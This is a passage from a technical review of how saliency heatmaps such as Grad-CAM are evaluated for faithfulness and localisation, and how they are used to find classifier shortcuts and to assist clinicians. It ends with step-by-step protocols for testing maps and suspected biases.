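The study also shows how much a method gains from using the class to be explained. Poolpol and colleagues removed the class information from Grad-CAM by using absolute gradients and averaging the maps over all three classes. Under attention masking, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the 0.512 for a random order. Plain attention rollout, which never uses the class, scored 0.413. Comparing ordinary Grad-CAM with plain rollout therefore partly measures the benefit of using class information.

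These results all come from one classifier, which was right only 57 percent of the time on a difficult task. A map can be faithful to a poor classifier, but the methods might rank differently on a more accurate classifier.

### Scores that depend on the shape of the map

According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), insertion scores improve when a map is more spread out, because secondary evidence is also added to the canvas, while deletion scores improve when the map is sharper.

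Grad-CAM can look like the most or the least faithful method, depending on whether a paper reports only insertion or only deletion scores. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compared 11 methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score, 0.630, and the worst deletion score, 0.165. Guided IG, a variant of integrated gradients, had the best deletion score, 0.038, but an insertion score of only 0.279.

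The likely reason is that removing the region Grad-CAM highlights takes out one solid patch, and the network can often still recognise the object from what surrounds it. Removing the pixels highlighted by a pixel-level map leaves small holes all over the object. These holes quickly ruin the prediction, though perhaps as much by damaging the texture as by removing the evidence the network had used.

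Some heatmaps score worse than a random baseline on the insertion test. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) ran the test on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The random baseline beat Occlusion, which measures the effect of covering each patch directly, in three of four comparisons, including one by 0.233 to 0.154. Random numbers are unlikely to explain a network better than covering parts of the image does, which suggests a problem with the test. The paper prefers deletion because it uses images closer to the original, and *Making Sense of Dependence* gives the same reason. The correlations from the hand-built colour counter also support deletion.

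Methods with strong theoretical backing often do badly too. Zhang and colleagues note in their work on InputIBA that integrated gradients and similar methods score relatively low on removal tests. In the 2020 comparison, integrated gradients scored 0.401 for degradation on ResNet-50, well below guided backpropagation. Either the theory or the test is based on the wrong properties, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

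### Retraining and imputation

*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) describes remove and retrain (ROAR) as an answer to the problem of unfamiliar images. ROAR removes the highest-ranked pixels from all the photographs and trains a new network on the altered images, so they are familiar to it. If accuracy still falls sharply, the removed pixels held information that the new network couldn't get from the remaining ones. Poolpol and colleagues recount that several methods did little better than random rankings on this test.

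ROAR requires a full training run for each attribution method and each share of pixels removed. It also tests a retrained network rather than the one the map explains. For the classifier that recognises trains by their tracks, a faithful map highlights the rails. When ROAR erases the rails from every photograph, the new network learns to recognise locomotives instead, and accuracy hardly drops. The faithful map then scores poorly because the photographs contained a second cue that the original network had ignored.

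The shape of the erased area can also reveal the class. If a map traces the outline of each locomotive, the erased area is shaped like a locomotive, and a retrained network can learn to recognize the class from that shape. Accuracy then stays high even though the locomotive's pixels are gone.

ROAD (remove and debias) skips the retraining. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so the filled area blends into its surroundings. This keeps the photograph closer to the images the network was trained on, and the outline of the hole carries less information. But smooth filling can leave some evidence in place. For example, a rail that enters a small hole from both sides may still be faintly visible across it, and the test would then understate how much the rail mattered. For a transformer, attention masking removes the need to choose a filler.

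### Localisation measures something else

Because removal tests are awkward, many papers test localisation instead and treat a map that covers the object as faithful. This can be wrong, because if a network recognises trains by their tracks, a faithful map would highlight the tracks rather than the train.

Deliberately improving one of the two measures does not always improve the other. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (October 2026) studied a training method that adds a penalty when the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped image differs from the original image's map flipped or cropped in the same way. They applied it to a ResNet-50 that sorts brain tumours into three types, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. The table gives averages over five splits of the patients.

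| | Ordinary training | With the map penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Brightest point inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of brightness inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation measures rose considerably. Of the three removal tests, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. For meningiomas, one of the tumour types, insertion got worse, from 0.96 to 0.90, while deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41. Akter and colleagues conclude that papers should report localisation and faithfulness separately, along with whatever property the training was meant to improve.

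The removal scores don't prove that faithfulness stayed the same. They vary by about 0.07 between splits, and they come from two different networks, one of which may lose confidence faster when any pixels are removed. A random control for each network would have helped to separate this difference in sensitivity from a difference in faithfulness.

The tumour outlines are a doubtful reference for judging the heatmaps. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a classifier can predict the tumour type in this dataset from tissue outside the tumour. For pituitary tumours, both networks were right more than 94 percent of the time, but the heatmap's brightest point fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13 percent of the images. Grad-CAM may have missed the evidence the networks used, or the networks may have relied on regions outside the tumour.

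Conversely, a map can be faithful and still leave out most of the object, because a classifier may need only a beak to recognise a bird, as Somani and Prasad point out in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*. They also found that the maps of two methods often overlap very little. On PASCAL VOC, the intersection over union between Grad-CAM and LIME, which hides groups of similar pixels, was often below 0.4. When two maps differ this much, at most one can be a complete account of the evidence the classifier used.

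### Tests with known answers

A test can avoid many of these problems if the researcher already knows what the network used. One way to know this is to alter the training data. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) modifies a dataset so that no classifier can reach high accuracy without relying on the added features. The features must be necessary for high accuracy because a network can ignore features that are merely informative. In one *AttributionLab* example, a trained network reached 100 percent accuracy on artificial images using only the objects near the edge, although those in the centre were equally informative.

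Another way is to make some regions unusable, as in the masked VGG-16 that couldn't see the bottom of the image.

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, generated new images for a trained network without changing the network itself. They started with random noise and adjusted the pixels of a small patch until the network gave a chosen class a high score. They then added conditions to build three kinds of test.

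- An irrelevant patch raises the score for another class, but adding or removing it leaves the score of the class under test almost unchanged. A good map keeps it dark.
- Two patches support two different classes. A good map moves from one to the other when the class changes. In a harder version there is only one patch, which supports one of the two classes and has no effect on the other.
- Two patches support the same class, and either is enough for the full score. A good map credits both.

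They averaged the irrelevant-patch results over 1,000 generated images.

| | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit given to an irrelevant patch (lower is better) | 0.135 | 0.452 | 0.211 |
| Similarity of two classes' maps, two patches (lower is better) | 0.176 | 0.469 | 0.191 |
| Similarity of two classes' maps, one patch (lower is better) | 0.050 | 0.845 | 0.295 |
| Correlation between the credit given to two sufficient patches (higher is better) | 0.243 | −0.571 | −0.223 |

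Grad-CAM did well on all four measures, and Khakzar and colleagues suggest that its low resolution may explain why it attributed little to the irrelevant patch. IBA was nearly as good with two patches. With one patch, it sometimes highlighted that patch for the wrong class too, consistent with its tendency to find some support for any class it is given. Its negative correlation in the last row means that when one sufficient patch was bright, the other tended to be dark, just as IBA may keep one locomotive and drop the other.

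A high value in the last row isn't always good. Guided backpropagation had the highest value, 0.703, but it also highlighted the irrelevant patch, so it was probably highlighting everything.

Both IBA and Grad-CAM++ assigned more importance to the irrelevant patch at early layers. For Grad-CAM++, the value rose from 0.453 at the last stage of a ResNet to 0.827 at the first, and for IBA, it rose from 0.211 to 0.315.

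The hand-built colour counter in *AttributionLab* gave similar results. Grad-CAM and IBA both passed the test of finding the pixels that counted in favour of a class, and IBA was more accurate. Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the images' true background colour, a very dark grey.

These results are encouraging for Grad-CAM, but the tests may favour it. The colour counter treats a red pixel the same wherever it is, so giving a whole feature map one weight does little harm. In the masked VGG-16, position mattered, and Grad-CAM failed. Generated patches on a background of noise are also very different from photographs. Passing a test with a known answer shows only that a method works under those conditions, although failing one does reveal a definite fault.

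### A minimal protocol

1. Fix the network, the class, the layer and the photographs before looking at any maps. Use the predicted class, and report wrong predictions separately from correct ones.
2. Tune the method's settings on other photographs. If the tuning used the degradation score, judge the result by another test as well.
3. Remove tiles in both orders and plot both curves. Use the same tiles for every method, and repeat the test with a second tile size, since the 2020 comparison changed its winner between 8 and 14 pixels.
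4. Use at least two fillers, for example the average colour and ROAD's imputation. For a transformer, use attention masking if the code allows it.
5. Run a random map through exactly the same procedure, with several draws for each photograph. Make it as coarse as the map under test, by filling a grid of the same size with random numbers and enlarging it in the same way, because scattered holes and solid patches do different amounts of damage.
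6. Add a second control that uses the heatmap of a different photograph. It has the same smoothness and the same habit of being bright in the middle, where most objects are. If it does as well as the real map, the score reflects where photographers place their subjects.
7. For each photograph, subtract the control's score from the map's score, and report the average difference with a confidence interval. If the random map does as well under one filler, that filler can't distinguish the map from chance, and its result shouldn't count for or against the method.
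8. Report localisation in a separate column, without averaging it into a faithfulness score.
9. Include one test with a known answer that resembles the real task. For a suspected shortcut, paste the rails into photographs without trains, confirm that the "train" score rises, and check whether the map highlights them.

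## Using the maps to find shortcuts and inform experts

In the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues used heatmaps to find a bias in a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses, and then tried to correct the bias.

### The doctor-or-nurse classifier

They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 on the top 250 results for each profession from a popular image search engine. The network did well on other photographs from the search engine, but its test accuracy was only 82 percent.

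The Grad-CAM maps were bright over people's faces and hair, and the network had mistaken several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. Selvaraju and colleagues then checked the search results and found that men appeared in 78 percent of the doctor photographs and women in 93 percent of the nurse photographs. They added photographs of female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of photographs per class the same, and retrained the network. The retrained network was 90 percent accurate on a more balanced test set.

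Both networks gave the same correct answer for one photograph of a nurse, but the first network's map highlighted her face, while the second's highlighted her short sleeves.

The maps suggested where to look, but they could not show that the network was using gender. A bright patch over a head could also come from a surgical cap or glasses, and each cell's receptive field is wide enough to include much of the clothing. The network's mistakes were more direct evidence that it was using gender.

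The count showed that gender would have been an effective shortcut. Calling every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been right for about 85.5 percent of the search results, the average of 78 and 93. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, the same rule would be right half the time. If the test set was roughly balanced in this way, a network with 82 percent accuracy must have used other evidence as well.

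Retraining gives the strongest support, because accuracy rose after the training photographs were changed to correct the suspected bias. But the new photographs may also have helped by adding variety. Training a control network with as many new photographs but the old proportions of men and women would have separated the two effects. The paper also doesn't state whether the 82 and 90 percent accuracies were measured on the same test photographs.

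The Grad-CAM paper also doesn't report separate accuracies for female doctors and male nurses. A network that got 98 percent of male doctors and female nurses right but only 66 percent of female doctors and male nurses would still average 82 percent if the four groups were the same size.

In an image of a doctor that the first network had misclassified as a nurse, the retrained network's map highlighted the white coat and stethoscope. These seem like more sensible cues than hair, but nurses use stethoscopes too, so the retrained network could still fail in a real hospital.

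### The Grad-CAM studies with people

Selvaraju and colleagues also ran two studies with crowd workers, both using Guided Grad-CAM. The fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM maps barely depends on the network's trained weights, so the results don't directly apply to ordinary Grad-CAM heatmaps.

In the first study, 43 workers had to say which of two objects a picture depicted. The researchers made 360 pictures by applying four methods to 90 pairs of a photograph and a class, and collected nine answers for each picture. Workers were right 61.23 percent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 percent with guided backpropagation alone. Adding Grad-CAM to deconvolution, a similar pixel-level method, raised the figure from 53.33 to 61.23 percent. Grad-CAM therefore made the pictures more specific to a class, though workers still chose the wrong object almost 40 percent of the time.

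In the second study, 54 workers compared visual explanations of predictions by VGG-16 and AlexNet. VGG-16 was the more accurate network, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20. The researchers used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so that the predictions wouldn't reveal which network was better. Workers rated the networks' relative reliability on a scale from −2 to 2, where 1 meant that VGG-16 seemed slightly more reliable and 2 that it seemed clearly more reliable. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

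Most of the preference for VGG-16 was therefore present without Grad-CAM. Workers may have just liked the look of VGG-16's pictures, and a test with one pair of networks can't rule that out. A better test would include pairs in which the less accurate network produces the more attractive pictures.

### Whether heatmaps improve people's decisions

Later studies gave people more realistic tasks. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies, of which 57.4 percent used Grad-CAM. Forty-seven of the 68 compared results with and without heatmaps. Of these, 55.3 percent found a benefit, 70.2 percent found no effect and 29.8 percent found harm. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can find different effects in different conditions, and they don't show how large the effects were.

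Heatmaps helped most consistently when people were looking for faults in a classifier, as in the doctor-or-nurse case. In two experiments, people who saw heatmaps were less likely to recommend a biased classifier for sale, although they didn't reject it completely. The maps helped with spurious correlations but not with faults such as wrong training labels. For those faults, participants tended to ignore the maps and judge by the predicted label. Developers told interviewers that heatmaps helped them form and test hypotheses, but some stopped searching once they had found an apparent problem in a few examples.

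Müller found no convincing evidence that heatmaps help people classify images of everyday objects, and usually none that they help medical experts read scans. People may take a map that highlights something informative as a sign that the prediction is correct, and so accept more of the network's mistakes. Heatmaps were more useful for teaching. Novices who saw them while learning to tell similar categories apart did better on a later test that didn't include heatmaps.

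A useful control is a heatmap that ignores the classifier. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) included one that marked the most noticeable object in the photograph. On ImageNet, people working with a classifier were about 6 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the classifier alone, whether they saw Grad-CAM, this control or only the classifier's confidence. So the gain can't be credited to Grad-CAM. Showing people three similar example photographs worked better than any of the heatmaps.

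People who have studied a network's heatmaps may still be unable to predict its answers on new images. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw maps from layer-wise relevance propagation predicted these answers correctly 60.7 percent of the time. When the network had missed an object, they were right only 43.8 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

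### CheXlocalize: heatmaps against radiologists

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested how well heatmaps locate disease. They published their benchmark, CheXlocalize, in a journal in October 2022.

The researchers trained networks to detect ten findings on chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs, and combined 30 networks for each design they tested. Two radiologists drew reference outlines of the findings on the test X-rays. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely experts' outlines match. The researchers turned each heatmap into an outline by keeping the values above a threshold. They measured the outline's intersection over union with the reference and the hit rate, which is the share of cases in which the heatmap's brightest point fell inside the reference outline. They scored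 only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding, so missed diagnoses didn't count against the heatmap.

Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best among the seven methods, which also included Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM and integrated gradients, but not IBA. It still did worse than the radiologists. Its overlap with the reference was on average 26.6 percent lower than theirs in the July 2022 preprint and 24.0 percent lower in the published version. Its hit rate was 29.4 percent lower.

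The results behind these averages varied widely between findings. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2 percent lower than the radiologists'. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 56.1 percent higher. Consolidation often has no sharp edge, so two radiologists may outline it quite differently, and a broad patch can match the reference well. The gap was largest for small findings and those with complex shapes, as expected from the coarse grid.

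Support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, are the most puzzling case. The networks detected them with a score of 0.969, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the map's brightest point fell on the device only 35.7 percent of the time, and the mean overlap was 0.163.

Wrong weights can't explain the misses if the maps came from the layer just before a standard DenseNet-121's pooling, where Grad-CAM's weights are exact. The cells may have been too large for a thin tube, or may have responded to a tube some distance away. The networks may also have relied on something that tends to accompany a device, such as the position of a patient who can't stand up. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know whether the model or the heatmap method caused the misses.

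They also found that Grad-CAM located findings better when the network was more confident. Researchers still use the benchmark. In February 2026, *MedicalPatchNet* used it to compare Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM with the maps of a new classifier that examines an X-ray patch by patch.

### A lung CT study from 2026

*Seeing Isn't Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, 2026) compared Grad-CAM maps from five networks that sort lung CT slices into normal, benign and malignant. Their accuracies ranged from 83 to 89 percent. DenseNet-161 was 88 percent accurate, but its maps often highlighted the edge of the scan. EfficientNet-B0's maps highlighted the tumour in one malignant slice and missed it in two others.

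Panboonyuen interprets the bright edges as a sign that DenseNet-161 had learned a shortcut. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the study didn't test it, for example by cropping the edges and rerunning the network. The study defines measures of localisation, faithfulness and consistency but reports no values for them. Its conclusions about the maps are based on looking at ten slices.

The paper also contradicts itself about the vision transformer. Its abstract describes Grad-CAM as much less faithful on the transformer, while its results describe the transformer's maps as the most precise. It doesn't name the layer used to make those maps, although the choice of layer can determine whether a transformer's map is informative or blank. The data are limited, with 1,190 slices from 110 patients in a single collection. The paper describes balancing the classes between the training and test sets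 but doesn't mention keeping each patient's slices in the same set. If one patient's slices were in both sets, the reported accuracies would be too high.

### What clinicians did with the maps

Comparing a map with an expert's outline doesn't test whether the map helps a doctor. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Grad-CAM was the most common method, used in 20 of them. Across all kinds of explanation, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust found an increase, and 23 of the 34 that measured decisions found an improvement.

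These counts are weaker evidence than they seem. Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers judged only eight to have a low risk of bias. Many studies also compared doctors using AI and explanations with doctors working alone, so the improvement may have come from the AI's predictions rather than the explanations.

One of the eight studies separated the effect of the maps from that of the predictions. Thirty-five neurosurgeons diagnosed 25 brain scans, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and then with SmoothGrad maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the prediction and to 88.5 percent with the maps, but the gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. In another of the studies, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM maps while treating patients, and did not change their diagnoses.

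Some results are more favourable. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found that explanations raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9 percent with AI but no explanations to 82.7 percent. But while 34 of the dermatologists did better with the explanations, 20 did worse. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists improved from 96.7 to 99.9 percent when they saw Grad-CAM maps. They read each scan without the map first, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the scan a second time.

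Only six studies in the review explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI had got wrong. Two found that explanations made decisions safer and two found the opposite. The two that found an improvement used explanations designed to make doctors question the AI.

IBA is not among the 33 methods in the reviewed studies. The earlier work that applied IBA to chest X-rays compared its maps with doctors' markings, which doesn't show whether seeing the maps helps doctors make better diagnoses.

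### A bad map or a bad classifier

Suppose a classifier detects pneumonia on a chest X-ray, and the heatmap is bright over the metal letter that marks the patient's left side. A radiologist has outlined the pneumonia in part of the right lung. The classifier may be using the letter, perhaps because one hospital in the training data had both a distinctive letter and many pneumonia patients. Or it may be using the lung, and the heatmap is wrong.

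The outline can also be incomplete. A brain tumour may displace the surrounding tissue, which a radiologist would count as evidence but not include in the outline. In the brain tumour study by Akter and colleagues, the brightest point was rarely inside a pituitary tumour, although the networks were usually right. They say this doesn't establish whether features outside the tumour contributed to the predictions.

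*The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* found that four algorithms for diagnosing bowel growths were more accurate when the heatmap covered more of the growth. A doctor could therefore take a badly placed map as a reason to look again. But the pituitary results show that this doesn't work for every classifier, so a hospital would have to test it on the classifier it uses.

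To find the cause, edit the letter and the lung separately and compare the predictions.

| Score without the letter | Score without the diseased area | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays the same | The classifier uses the letter, and the map is right about it |
| Stays the same | Falls | The classifier uses the lung, and the map is wrong |
| Falls | Falls | The classifier uses both, and the map is incomplete |
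| Stays the same | Stays the same | Either one is enough, or the evidence is elsewhere |

In the last case, removing both at once helps to distinguish the two explanations. If the score then falls, either one was probably enough.

### Confirming a suspected shortcut

*Mask of Truth*, a 2025 paper on medical classifiers that rely on irrelevant parts of an image, notes that methods for detecting such biases often look for only one type, which must be known in advance. Heatmaps can suggest biases that nobody had thought of. The following steps test a suspected bias.

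1. Write down the suspicion as a claim that could turn out false, such as "the network uses the metal letter to detect pneumonia". Base it on maps for a random sample of images, including ones that the network classified correctly.
2. Count how often the feature appears with each class in the training data, and work out how accurate a rule based on it alone would be. This shows whether the network had a reason to learn the shortcut, not whether it did.
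3. Remove the feature from a set of images and record the change in the class score. Make an equally large edit somewhere unimportant as a control. If the probability of pneumonia falls from 90 to 35 percent without the letter but only to 88 percent after the control edit, the letter matters. Fill the gap with realistic background, and try more than one filler, because in the breast MRI study black patches lowered the classifier's confidence almost equally wherever they were.
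4. Add the feature to images of the other class. If the letter raises the pneumonia score of healthy lungs, the result doesn't depend on how well you filled a hole.
5. Test the network on new images in which the feature and the class don't go together, and report the accuracy for each combination. For the doctor-or-nurse classifier, that means separate figures for male doctors, female doctors, male nurses and female nurses. For a medical classifier, use new patients, preferably from another hospital.
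6. Retrain the network on data in which the feature no longer predicts the class. Train a control network on the same amount of new data with the old proportions, and repeat both several times. Test all the networks on the same new images.
7. Repeat the edits on the retrained network. A map that now highlights the lung is encouraging, but the network may have replaced the letter with another shortcut, such as the shape of the scan's border.
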